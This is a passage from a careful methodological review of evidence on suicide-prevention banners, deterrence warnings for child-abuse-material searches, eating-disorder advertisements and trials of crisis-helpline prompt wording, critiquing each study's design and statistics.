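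### Bing and Google users in four regions

Cheng and Yom-Tov used two sets of search records. One contained every Bing search in the four regions over ten months, along with the pages that Bing displayed and the ones people clicked. The other came from an Internet Explorer toolbar whose users had agreed to share their searches on any search engine. The researchers used the toolbar data to check whether people who had searched about suicide in June 2017 did so again by the end of August. Yom-Tov works for Microsoft, which owns Bing.

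| Region | Banner on Bing | Banner on Google | Bing users who searched again | Google users who searched again | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | 46.7% | 49.8% | .20 |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | 45.7% | 50.8% | .27 |
| Hong Kong | No | Yes | 69.6% | 75.0% | .67 |
| Taiwan | No | Yes | 80.1% | 75.5% | .31 |

Both search engines showed a banner in the United States and Britain, so those rows can't be used to compare people who saw one with people who didn't. In Hong Kong, people who saw a banner were slightly more likely to search again, and in Taiwan they were slightly less likely. Chance could easily explain either difference.

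These two comparisons seem to include few people. Cheng and Yom-Tov do not give the number of users behind each percentage, but the percentages and P values are consistent with 23 Bing users and 28 Google users in Hong Kong, and 156 and 188 in Taiwan. With groups of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of 19 percentage points to a rise of 30 in Hong Kong, and from a drop of 13 points to a rise of 4 in Taiwan.

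Even with more users, the comparison would have a weakness. Internet Explorer used Bing by default, so many Google users had presumably chosen to switch, and they may have differed from Bing users in other ways. The two search engines also rank pages differently. Bing's results in Taiwan were unusually bad. Pages that encouraged suicide or explained methods made up 13.8 percent of the displays of suicide-related pages, and pages that discouraged it made up only 15.0 percent. If Google's results were better or worse, that could have hidden an effect of the banner or made it look as if there was one.

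### People who clicked the banner and people who did not

The paper's abstract states that displaying a banner was not associated with a change in later suicide searches (P = .42). In the body, that P value is for a different comparison, between people who clicked the banner and people who did not. Of those who clicked, 38.6 percent later searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1 percent of those who didn't.

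Comparing people who clicked a banner with those who scrolled past cannot measure the effect of showing it, because the banner was shown to both groups. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of clicking, since people who click may already be in greater distress or more willing to accept help.

The estimate is also less precise than the size of the data suggests, because only about 780 of the 49,950 people analyzed (1.6 percent) clicked the banner, judging from the paper's test statistics. The interval around the difference runs from about 5 percentage points fewer repeat searchers among those who clicked to about 2 points more.

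Of the people who clicked the banner, 83.7 percent also clicked another link on the page, compared with 91.5 percent of those who ignored the banner. So the banner rarely replaced the ordinary search results, although it may have drawn a few people away from them.

### Why the regression gives no answer

Cheng and Yom-Tov also fitted a regression to about 20 million observations from Bing to test whether a banner changed a person's chance of clicking on a given page. They found no significant association (the estimated coefficient for the banner was 9.3, with a standard error of 34).

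In this type of model, a coefficient of 9.3 means that the banner multiplies the odds of a click by about 11,000, which is implausible. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly −57 to 76, so it includes every plausible effect in either direction.

The model cannot separate the effect of the banner from the effect of the region because the two almost always coincide. The researchers chose their English searches because those searches had triggered Bing's banner, and Bing showed no banner in Hong Kong or Taiwan. Nearly every American and British search therefore came with a banner, and no search in the other two regions did. Adding 10 to the banner's coefficient and subtracting 10 from those for Hong Kong and Taiwan would fit the data almost equally well. This is more or less what happened, as the coefficients for Hong Kong and Taiwan are −10.0 and −10.1, each with the same standard error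 of 34. The data already include twenty million observations, and adding more from the same four regions would not solve the problem.

### What the null result can exclude

If Google and Bing users in Taiwan were otherwise alike, the study makes it unlikely that banners stop more than about 13 in 100 people from searching again, but it can't rule out smaller effects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 76 percent in the share of people who search again, a study would need about 1,700 users in each group, roughly ten times as many as the Taiwanese comparison appears to have had.

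A useful banner might well have a much smaller effect than that. In the 2019 American advertising campaign, about 0.6 percent of displays led to a call. If a banner did as well, and every caller then stopped searching about suicide, the share of people who searched again would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. None of these comparisons could have detected a change that small, so a null result is to be expected whether the banner works modestly or not at all.

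Repeat searches are also hard to interpret because the count includes searches for a helpline. A person who sees the banner and then looks up the Samaritans counts the same as one who looks up a method. Cheng and Yom-Tov counted searches for prevention resources separately but did not measure calls to helplines. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, only about four people in total searched for these resources.

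A person who stops searching is not necessarily safer. Cheng and Yom-Tov note, when discussing another result, that people may stop because they have found the information they wanted or because they have harmed themselves. One of their models included only people who used Bing for at least seven days in a row, so it left out anyone who died or went into hospital soon after the first search.

The same limits apply to the paper's statement that banners do no harm. In Hong Kong, about 10 of the 28 Google users went on to search for suicide methods, compared with 6 of the 23 Bing users. Those numbers are far too small to suggest that the banner caused harm or to show that it didn't.

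Cheng and Yom-Tov recommend keeping the banners, partly because mouse-tracking research had found that people pay attention to them. They place more emphasis on the ordinary search results. The share of displayed pages that discouraged suicide was the only factor that predicted later searches for prevention resources (hazard ratio 1.18). Their advice may be good, but this finding is a correlation. People already looking for help tend to type searches that bring up more of these pages, and the researchers could adjust only for the words people used.

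### Google's panel for searches for child sexual abuse material

The best field evaluation of a Google panel concerns the one that Google has shown since 2013 above the results when someone appears to be searching for sexual images of children. The older version carried a notice that such material is illegal and directed people to hotlines for reporting it. In February 2025 Google replaced it with a version that warns of the consequences and offers confidential help to people who want to stop.

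*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people who searched for this material did so again in the same session, which could last from a few minutes to a day. Its difference-in-differences analysis compared 696,653 sessions from nine countries that got the new panel, including the United States, Germany and Australia, with 371,673 sessions from Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google never showed a panel.

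The share of sessions with a repeat search fell by 3.8 percentage points more in the treated countries than in the comparison countries (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). The estimate was 5.6 points among European countries alone.

This is the effect of replacing an old panel with a new one. The treated countries had a panel both before and after the launch, so, as Umbach and colleagues point out, the study does not estimate the effect of adding a panel to a search engine that had none. The old panel may already have deterred many people or hardly any.

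The researchers also had little data to check whether the two groups of countries had been following the same trend. Google deletes such detailed records after 90 days, and the team chose its comparison countries only in April, so the data begin little more than three weeks before the launch. A statistical test found no difference in trend over those weeks, but it was unlikely to detect one in so short a period.

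As a second check, the researchers planned to compare people within the same country, such as users in the United States who searched in English and saw the new panel with those who searched in Spanish and did not. This would have guarded against events that affected only one country. They had to abandon the check because the two language groups' trends already differed before the launch.

One such event occurred in the fifth week, when Danish police arrested a former politician for possessing this kind of material and many Danes looked up the story. These users typically made one search and left, which lowered the rate of repeat searches in the comparison group and made the new panel look less effective for about two weeks. This distortion is easy to see, but with only five comparison countries, a smaller distortion could go unnoticed, and the narrow confidence interval does not account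 for that possibility.

Google employees led the study, and several co-authors work for organisations that provide the help services or campaign against such material. Google does not share the data, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. But the paper reports the failed check and urges companies to use randomised trials for future launches.

### Clicks on help and visits to helplines

Across the nine countries, 0.73 percent of sessions included a click on one of the help services, or about 5,000 clicks. The session total seems to include sessions from before the launch, when the panel had no such buttons. If so, the rate after the launch was about 0.9 percent. Umbach and colleagues note that 0.73 percent is low compared with click-through rates for suicide prevention, citing the advertising campaigns by Onie and colleagues.

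The redesign's effect is easier to see in Britain because the old panel there already had a button for the charity service Stop It Now. The share of British sessions in which users clicked on help rose from 0.5 percent in the month before the launch to 1.7 percent in the month after. There was no comparison group, but an abrupt threefold rise is hard to explain by an underlying trend.

Visits to the services' websites rose too. The estimated jump was about 33 visitors a day in Britain, 6 each in Australia and Canada, and 1 in Ireland. The estimate for Germany was 58, but it is very uncertain, partly because the German service was also advertising on social media. A French service averaged 70 visitors a week in the first six weeks of 2025 and 179 a week from late February to mid-May, although its traffic was already rising before the launch.

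For Britain, Australia and Ireland, the researchers counted only visits that came through the panel. Some of those visitors may otherwise have clicked an ordinary result, so panel visits can rise without total visits rising. The figures also leave out people who phoned without clicking, so the true effect on contacts could be larger or smaller.

### Warnings on Pornhub

A second evaluation covers the British version of the pornography site Pornhub. From February 2021, a search for terms associated with child sexual abuse material brought up a warning that such material is illegal, along with a referral to Stop It Now. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot that gave prewritten answers and referred people to the same service.

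Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that searches for sexual images of children became less common between 2021 and 2023, and that 82 percent of sessions with a warning had only one warning. The Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that developed the chatbot, announced in *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* (2024) that the trial had "demonstrated" that the chatbot and warning can reduce such searches.

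The data don't justify so firm a claim. The evaluators had planned to include a period before the warning existed, but the records they received began in July 2021, five months after its launch, so they could not tell whether searches had already been falling. The 82 percent figure also lacks a baseline, since nobody knows how many people would have made just one such search without a warning. Some of the terms were ambiguous enough that people may have triggered the warning by accident.

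There was one opportunity to see what the chatbot added, because the site switched it off for four weeks in July 2023. The evaluators compared three Julys:

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

The lower rate in 2022 is consistent with the chatbot having deterred some searches. But the site had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off, and many other things could have changed over the year.

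Few people sought help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 calls or chats from 46 people. That is one known contact for about every 41,000 displays. The chatbot was busiest at around 10 p.m., an hour after the helpline closed on most weekdays, so some people who were ready to talk could not reach anyone.

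Requests for information also fell faster than the number of times the chatbot appeared, with the sharpest decline after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suspect that the same users kept seeing the message and stopped responding to it. A suicide banner could well have the same problem, since many people search about suicide repeatedly and see identical text each time.

### Warnings compared with no warning

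Unlike the Google and Pornhub evaluations, a small experiment by Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, had a randomly chosen group that saw no message. The researchers set up a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, as a legal stand-in for abuse material. When 474 young men tried to visit it, the researchers randomly sent them either straight to the landing page or to one of three warnings first.

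Three quarters of the men who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 35 to 47 percent of those who saw one. Messages that offered therapeutic help were as effective, or nearly as effective, as messages that threatened consequences. This is strong evidence that a message at the right moment can interrupt what a person is about to do. But the evidence covers only that moment, and the men could have gone to another site a minute later.

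Getting more people to click on help does not necessarily change what they search for. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) studied a search engine for the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. The search engine blocks searches for abuse material and shows a warning with links to help. After a redesign in September 2025, the share of warnings that led to a click on help rose from 8.73 to 15.67 percent. On days when the site chose the message at random, every persuasive message led to more clicks than a neutral one, so the wording accounted for part of the rise.

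The rate of banned searches showed no detectable change, though a company that tracked only clicks would have seen a great success. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that the site's earlier warnings had already deterred the people whom a warning could deter. Their estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about a quarter in the odds of a banned search or a rise of 13 percent.

### Deterring a crime and preventing a suicide

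The reduction in searches for abuse material is poor evidence about suicide banners. Umbach and colleagues expected a panel to deter people partly by making them feel watched. Someone who searches for illegal images has reason to fear the police, and the new panel mentions the consequences of continuing. A suicide banner contains no threat, and adding one would be cruel and probably counterproductive. Several people who contacted Stop It Now after seeing the Pornhub warning were panicking about being on a watch list or going to jail. A suicidal person who was similarly afraid of being watched might avoid help altogether.

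Google also removes abuse material from its search results, but leaves the ordinary results in place below a suicide banner. People who see the abuse panel therefore have another reason to give up, because they can't find what they were looking for.

More fundamentally, panels for abuse-material searches and panels for suicide searches have different goals. A drop in searches for abuse material is a gain in itself if it reflects lower demand, whatever else happens in the searcher's life. But Google can't tell from its records whether a person has given up or switched to a dark-web browser. For suicide, the number of searches matters only as a clue to whether the person is in danger, and someone who stops searching may have called a friend or made an attempt.

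The findings on help-seeking probably carry over better. In both cases a person has to notice a panel, believe the service is meant for them and overcome shame or fear to contact it. The British figures suggest that the panel's design can make a large difference to how many people take the first of these steps, but they don't show how large the difference would be for suicide.

### Advertisements for people seeking pro-anorexia content

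An experiment on eating disorders is a closer parallel to suicide-related searches, because the people searching are mainly a danger to themselves. In *Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements*, Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues (2018) bought advertisements on Bing in the United States in the spring of 2016. They appeared when people searched for content that presents anorexia as a way of life, or for eating disorders in general. Some advertisements linked to official information from the National Eating Disorders Association or the National Institute of Mental Health. Others linked to a pro-anorexia forum whose members behaved less harmfully online than those of similar forums, according to the team's earlier work.

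Bing showed the advertisements 25,554 times, and people clicked 217 times (0.85 percent). The researchers compared people's searches before and after the advertisements appeared, including those of people who had not clicked.

| Group | People | Searches for pro-anorexia content | Searches about self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw an advertisement for the forum | 87 | −34.0% | −37.2% |
| Saw an advertisement for an official site | 1,676 | −15.5% | −3.2% |
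| Saw none of the advertisements | 10,000 | +57.1% | +4.1% |

Searches for treatment rose among people who saw the forum's advertisement, rose less among people who saw no advertisement, and fell among people who saw an advertisement for an official site. If the advertisements caused these differences, the results would raise doubts about the usual practice of pointing people to an official resource.

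The people who saw an advertisement may not be comparable to those who did not. Although Yom-Tov and colleagues describe the study as a randomised controlled trial, chance did not decide who saw an advertisement. The researchers had to bid against other advertisers for each search, and Bing's auction determined whether one of their advertisements appeared. People whose searches attracted higher bids from other companies were therefore more likely to be in the unexposed group. Searches rose by 57 percent in that group, which suggests that it differed from the others in some way, since not seeing an advertisement is unlikely to make people search more.

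Each advertisement was supposed to lead to a randomly chosen website. An even split of the 1,763 people among the three websites would have shown about 590 of them an advertisement for the forum, but only 87 saw one, so something other than chance must have affected the groups. The percentages in the table are also based on totals of 215, 2,650 and 11,314, which do not match the numbers of people.

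A drop in searches is hard to interpret here too. People who discovered the forum could have read about anorexia there instead of returning to Bing. Yom-Tov and colleagues think a real loss of interest is more likely, because the same people searched more for treatment. Similarly, people who saw an advertisement for an official site may have searched less for treatment because they had found what they needed, but so few people clicked that this could explain only a small part of the drop.

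The more of the advertisements people had already seen, the more their searches about suicide increased, and their searches for treatment also increased. People who search more see more advertisements, so a worsening crisis could produce the same pattern even if the advertisements had no effect. Yom-Tov and colleagues describe the increase as small and call for more research on whether it reflects harm.

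## Whether better wording gets more people to use crisis services

A company unwilling to withhold its crisis prompt from anyone can still compare two versions of it. Such a trial is easier to justify because everyone in it sees a crisis resource. It shows which version more people act on, but not whether either version is better than no prompt.

Two randomised trials have tested a barrier-reduction message, a short text that answers the reason a person gives for not contacting a crisis line. In an American trial on the app Koko, people who got the message were more likely to say they had used a crisis service. In a Dutch trial modelled on it, the message did not increase clicks on a helpline link.

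### Why people do not call

Most people who seek help in a crisis turn to someone other than a crisis line. In a US survey, *Mental Health Crises and Help Seeking Among US Adults in 2024*, 17.5 percent of those who had sought help in a crisis had contacted 988, compared with 53.2 percent who had gone to a health care provider and 39.8 percent who had gone to family and friends. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a small survey that included only people who had used AI during a crisis, helplines also ranked fairly low among the resources respondents said they would use in one.

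Koko's users post about stressful situations and receive replies from other users. Before the trial, Koko asked thousands of them why they had avoided the crisis resources it showed them, and raters coded 245 of the answers. About 13 percent thought they were not in danger or could handle the situation themselves. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, wrote messages for five other common reasons but not for this one. They could not know whether a particular user was mistaken, and feared that contradicting people would make the message seem irrelevant or dismissive.

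The Dutch trial ran on the website of 113 Suicide Prevention, the national helpline, which offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, asked people with high scores why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The table shows the reasons in both trials, though Koko users could choose several and Dutch participants chose one.

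| Koko users unlikely to use the resources | Share | Dutch participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I just want to chat | 53% | My problems are not serious enough | 27% |
| I don't want the police called | 43% | The helpline can't help me | 21% |
| My thoughts are too intense | 31% | I'm scared to talk about my feelings | 19% |
| I don't trust professionals | 20% | I would rather solve it myself | 12% |
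| I don't have a phone | 14% | I'm scared that people will find out | 11% |
| | | Other reasons | 10% |

The most common answer among the Dutch respondents is worrying because these people scored about 33 out of 50 on average, and the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts is 21. Many of them evidently did not think severe suicidal thoughts were a good enough reason to call.

The reasons people give also depend on how they are asked. In an earlier pilot, Dutch test-takers wrote their reasons in their own words. The most common, given 259 times in 1,083 answers, was that talking to a counsellor would not work, according to the trial's protocol, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2023). When the trial offered a list, more people chose "not serious enough". A company that based its messages on only one of these surveys could easily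 address the wrong reason.

A phone number by itself addresses none of these reasons, and AI assistants seldom ask about them. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that only 2.0 percent of chatbot replies urging a simulated user to seek outside help included a question about barriers.

### How Koko chose the people in its trial

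Between 10 August and 20 September 2017, Koko randomly assigned all 39,450 new users to one of two groups when they created an account. Users in both groups had the same app until the system flagged one of their posts as a possible crisis. The system flagged posts from 1,580 of the 29,304 people who posted, and the results include only those 1,580.

The classifier checked posts for signs that someone might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm, whether self-inflicted or from abuse. If its confidence was above 0.95, its classification was used without human review. Otherwise three trained moderators reviewed the post, which took 77 seconds on average.

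Jaroszewski and colleagues tested the classifier on more than 10,000 posts that people had labelled. It detected 64 percent of the crisis posts and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the others. Of the posts it flagged, 90 percent were crisis posts.

The flags were probably correct less often in the trial than in the test. The test results imply that roughly a fifth of the test posts described a crisis, whereas the live system flagged only 5.4 percent of the people who posted. If sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, only about 65 percent of those flags would have been correct. The moderators may have raised that share, but the users' answers suggest a similar one. Of the people flagged, 65.5 percent agreed that they were in a crisis. Another 281 people said that the system had misread their post, and 264 said they had been writing about someone else.

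Jaroszewski and colleagues kept all of these people in the analysis. They reasoned that fear of the police might lead someone both to avoid a hotline and to deny being in a crisis. This was sensible, but it means the trial measured the message's effect on a group that included some people who were in no danger.

### What the Koko message did

Both groups saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The comparison group then returned to the app. The other group first had to answer, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Anyone who chose "very likely" also returned to the app. Everyone else saw the menu of five reasons and could tap each one to read a reply of two or three sentences. The reply about the police, for example, was that emergency services visit in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

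Five hours later, Koko sent a follow-up asking whether the person had tried any of the resources. Only 652 people (41.3 percent) answered, typically about 11 hours after seeing the list.

| | With the message | List only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported using a resource, among people who answered | 48.9% (159 of 325) | 39.8% (130 of 327) | 9.1 points |
| Reported using a resource, among everyone flagged | 20.5% (159 of 775) | 16.1% (130 of 805) | 4.4 points |

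The paper's abstract reports a 23 percent increase, which is the relative difference between 39.8 and 48.9 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that increase runs from 3 to 46 percent, so the true effect could be very small even if the follow-up answers are accurate.

Jaroszewski and colleagues call the comparison in the bottom row an intention-to-treat analysis. It includes everyone flagged, but counts all 928 people who did not answer as not having used a resource. If 10 percent of the nonrespondents in the message group had used one, and 17 percent of those in the comparison group, the message would have had no effect. The researchers also estimated the missing answers statistically and got nearly the same result as from the people who answered. But these estimates could draw only on the little Koko had recorded about its anonymous users.

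A bigger problem is that the outcome is based on what people told the chatbot. People in the message group had just told it how likely they were to use the resources, and most of them had then seen messages meant to change their minds, so they knew which answer was wanted. The comparison group had neither experience. A wish to please could therefore have raised the reported rate more in the message group.

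The follow-up question was also loose, since a person who opened a crisis line's website and closed it again could truthfully say they had tried it. About 41 percent of people who had said the system misread their post still reported using a resource. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some of them had been in a crisis after all, but it could equally mean that very little counted as "trying" a resource. For about two in five of the people who said yes, the trial has no record of which resource they used. The rest named a text line about three times as often as a telephone hotline, which fits with so many users wanting to chat.

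### The question or the messages

Even if the increase is real, the messages may not have caused it. The trial compared people who got a question followed by the messages with people who got neither, so the question alone might have prompted some people to act. It asked them to predict their own behaviour, which makes people think about it, and some may have wanted to do what they had just said they would.

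Of the people in the message group who answered the follow-up, only 21.8 percent had said they were very likely to use the resources. Of these, 69.0 percent later reported using them, compared with 43.3 percent of the reluctant people who went on to the menu. The comparison group was not asked how likely they were to use the resources, so its reluctant members can't be identified and compared with the people who saw the messages.

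Jaroszewski and colleagues found that neither the number nor the type of reasons a person explored was associated with later use of a crisis service. If the messages worked by correcting misconceptions, people who read more of them should have been more likely to use one. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest association, but the result is still a reason to doubt that the text itself made the difference.

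Robert Morris, one of the trial's three authors, co-founded Koko, which was then a for-profit company selling safety services to social networks. The paper discloses this, and the other two authors were independent academics. Morris's connection to Koko is a good reason to want an independent replication, though it does not make the result wrong.

The 23 percent figure has since spread without most of these qualifications. *Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* (2025), a systematic review, states in its abstract that digital interventions raised the use of crisis services by 23 percent, though it rates the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. It also dates the trial to 2022 and says that all the trials it covers had fewer than 300 participants, but Koko's was larger.

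### The Dutch attempt to repeat the result

Between October and December 2022, Van der Burgt and colleagues randomly assigned 1,222 people to two groups. All of them had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to call. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. One group then read general advice similar to what the self-test normally gives, and the other read a message written for the reason each person had chosen.

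The tailored message began with friendly advice, followed by a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors. It also said that the helpline receives an average of 450 requests a day, to show readers that they were not alone. Van der Burgt and colleagues based the message on persuasion research but avoided pressure, and the text assured readers that the helpline respected their decision.

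At the end, participants chose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Among the 772 who finished, 33.1 percent of those with the tailored message chose the helpline (122 of 369), compared with 35.7 percent of those with the general advice (144 of 403). The odds ratio was 0.87, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.18. That interval corresponds to a range from a drop of nearly 10 percentage points in the share choosing the helpline to a rise of about 4.

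This was a fair test of the effect Koko had reported, because the protocol set the sample size to detect the same rise, from 39 to 49 percent. That rise corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, well above the upper limit of 1.18. A smaller benefit or a small loss remains possible.

The tailored message did raise people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline, from 2.41 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with a rise from 2.40 to 2.55 in the other group. They were also slightly more satisfied with the self-test. Nepal and colleagues note that interventions to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes towards it but, on average, have not changed what they do. Van der Burgt and colleagues find the difference of about 0.2 points in stated likelihood encouraging. It would be if it led to more calls, but the helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether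 it did.

The dropout rate was 39.5 percent among people assigned the tailored message and 34.2 percent among those assigned the general advice. Chance could explain the difference, but only barely, and the longer text may also have lost some readers. If everyone who dropped out is counted as not having clicked, the click rates are 20.0 percent with the tailored message and 23.5 percent with the general advice. The researchers' own analysis, which included everyone assigned and used estimates for the missing answers, also found no increase in clicks from the tailored message.

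The results were much the same for men and for middle-aged people (40 to 70), two groups the helpline particularly wanted to reach. In the middle-aged group, 32 percent clicked with the tailored message and 27 percent without it, but those percentages represent only 24 and 26 people, in groups of unequal size.

### Why a third clicked in both groups

About a third of the people who finished the Dutch trial pressed the helpline button, whichever text they had read, while fewer than 10 percent of ordinary test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Even if all the dropouts count as not clicking, the trial's rate is 22 percent. This may be the trial's most interesting result, though the researchers did not set out to test it. One would have expected a lower rate than usual, since the trial left out the people who were most likely to call.

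The general advice was close to what ordinary test-takers read, so the wording cannot explain the increase, but the two buttons might. People who finish the ordinary self-test can close the page without deciding anything, whereas participants had to choose between leaving and getting help, and pressing "helpline" took no more effort than pressing "exit". If the buttons did cause the increase, their effect was much larger than that of any wording in either trial, and developers could quickly add similar buttons to a search engine or chatbot.

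But the participants differed from ordinary test-takers in other ways. They had agreed to join a study, which probably selected people who were more cooperative or more hopeful about the helpline. Those who finished had persisted through several pages of questions. They had twice rated how likely they were to call and had thought about what was stopping them, and either step could have changed their minds. The numbers may also measure different acts, since pressing a button at the end of a survey is different from finding a contact page on a website. Some participants may have just wanted to see what was behind the button.

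A trial could settle this by showing the two buttons to a random half of ordinary test-takers and counting how many chats and calls followed in each group. It should also count how many people left the page early, since requiring an answer could make some people leave.

### Why the two trials disagree

A rough comparison of the two odds ratios gives a P value of about .02, so chance alone does not explain the gap very well. The trials differed in several ways that could account for it.

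| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | Everyone flagged, without opting in to the study | Volunteers with severe suicidal thoughts |
| People very likely to seek help | Included | Excluded |
| Comparison group | List of resources, no questions | Same questions, general advice |
| Outcome | Self-report, typically 11 hours later | Button pressed within minutes |
| People not in the main result | 58.7% | 36.8% |

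The most likely explanation seems to be that the two trials treated their comparison groups differently. Koko did not ask its comparison group whether they would use the resources or what was stopping them. In the Dutch trial, both groups answered such questions, so the groups differed only in the text they saw. If the questions account for most of the effect and the text adds little, Koko's trial would find an effect and the Dutch one would not. This would also explain why the number of messages a person read made no difference on Koko, and it would fit the high click rate in both Dutch groups.

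The difference in outcomes may matter as much, since Koko recorded what people said and the Dutch trial recorded what they did. The Dutch message did appear to work on the one measure that, like Koko's, relied on people's own statements. Perhaps both messages made people speak more favourably about getting help without making them more likely to get it. But a person may need a few hours to work up the courage to call, and Koko's follow-up could have recorded a call that came too late for the Dutch button to capture.

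The messages also addressed different beliefs. A fear that the police will come is partly a factual matter, and a sentence of fact can answer it. It is harder to convince someone in two paragraphs that their problems are serious or that talking will help. For this reason, Koko had left out the belief that one is not in danger. The Dutch trial addressed a very similar belief, which turned out to be the most common one. Visitors to a helpline's own website may also have fewer misconceptions about it than teenagers on a chat app.

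These explanations are untested guesses, and research has been slow. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, the 2026 review, searched for studies up to September 2025 and included only three on outreach messages, which had mixed results. No randomised trial of crisis-prompt wording seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Van der Burgt and colleagues planned to try video next.

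*Facilitating Use of the Veterans Crisis Line in High-Risk Patients*, from the VA Office of Research and Development, describes a trial of a stronger intervention than text, with a longer follow-up. The trial involved 301 American veterans in hospital after a suicidal crisis. A therapist discussed with each patient what kept them from using the Veterans Crisis Line, then sat with them while they made a practice call. The researchers asked about contacts with the line for a year afterwards. A website could offer a practice chat, though without a therapist present in person.

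### Offering something other than a hotline

If half of reluctant users just want to chat, offering them something other than a hotline may matter more than wording the invitation to call better. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research has examined whether young people use the hotlines that social networks show them automatically, or whether another approach would do more for hope and help-seeking. Their randomised trial, which Morris also co-authored, tested a single-session intervention (a short programme completed in one sitting) inside a social network.

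In such a trial, a group offered an exercise would probably report more use than a group offered a hotline, even if the exercise helped them less, because tapping through an exercise on the same screen is far easier than calling a stranger. The trial can show that one approach gets more people to a crisis line only if both groups have the same crisis services available and the researchers count contacts with those services separately.

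An earlier study on the social network Tumblr shows the alternative more clearly. More than 1,300 keywords, including deliberate misspellings, triggered a panel with links to the Lifeline and other services. The user also got a direct message from Koko's chatbot, which could lead to peer support, crisis lines or a five-to-eight-minute mini-course. One mini-course encourages people to plan an enjoyable activity, another teaches them to look at a problem differently, and a third offers alternatives to self-harm.

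Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022) report in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* that users completed the courses 6,179 times in about a year. Between 25 and 57 percent of those who started a course finished it. People who finished either of the two courses that measured hopelessness felt considerably less hopeless afterward, with an average drop of more than 0.8 standard deviations of the change.

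Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the drop the courses caused, because people tend to seek support when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better a few minutes later anyway. The figures also leave out everyone who gave up partway, who presumably found the course less helpful. The evidence is better for the longer versions. Dobias and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 2,452 adolescents in which a course of 20 to 30 minutes reduced depressive symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive programme of similar form. It is unknown whether a quarter of the material would have a proportionate effect, or any, and the trial did not specifically recruit people in crisis.

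### Whether to use the word "suicide"

Many people decide from a prompt's first few words whether to read the rest. Onie and colleagues took advice on their Australian advertisements from people with experience of suicidal thoughts. These advisers disagreed about whether the first few words should include "suicide". Some thought the word would put off people who did not see their own thoughts as suicidal, while others thought being direct would reduce the stigma and show people that the service was meant for them.

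To find out, the team ran a second campaign in August 2022. Its advertisements were nearly identical to those in the March campaign, which had avoided the word, but opened with phrases such as "Are you feeling suicidal?" The table compares the two campaigns. As before, a conversion is any of four actions on the landing page, such as clicking to call a service or staying for two minutes.

| Type of search | Clicks per display, without "suicide" | With "suicide" | Conversions per display, without "suicide" | With "suicide" |
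|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, without mention of suicide | 5.11% | 2.77% | 1.12% | 0.59% |
| Explicitly suicidal | 3.50% | 4.93% | 1.10% | 2.13% |
| Seeking help for suicidal thoughts | 6.33% | 8.85% | 1.88% | 2.23% |

One paragraph of the paper gives the click rate for explicit searches as the rate for searches for help, and vice versa. The table follows the paper's other comparisons, which agree with the March campaign's results.

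The word "suicide" seems to have put off people who searched about loneliness or debt and attracted people who had already used such language. The drop after distress searches is too large to be chance, but the gain after explicit searches is much less certain. The difference in clicks was not quite statistically significant (P = .052). The difference in conversions was (P = .02), but judging from the percentages, it rests on only 19 conversions in the August campaign and 37 in the larger March one.

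The campaigns also ran five months apart, so anything that changed between March and August could have affected the results, including the news, competing advertisements and Google's own banner. Onie and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the study as nonrandomised. But a general change between the campaigns would not easily explain why clicks fell after one type of search and rose after the others, so the opposite directions are more convincing than the size of either effect.

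Fewer clicks after distress searches could be a good or a bad result. Most people who search about debt are not suicidal, and Onie and colleagues suggest that some may have clicked on the vaguer advertisement without realising what it was for. Search data can't show whether the explicit wording mainly turned those people away, which would make the campaign more efficient, or turned away people who were suicidal but did not yet think of themselves that way, which would be the opposite of what the team wanted.

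More than 90 percent of the displays in the August campaign followed searches about distress, so they dominate the totals. Across all searches, conversions fell from 1.17 to 0.72 percent of displays. A charity that looked only at the total would have dropped the word "suicide", even though the explicit version did better after the searches that most clearly signalled danger. A search engine can match the wording to the search that triggered the prompt. It could also run both versions at once and assign them to users at random, which would rule out season as the explanation for the difference.

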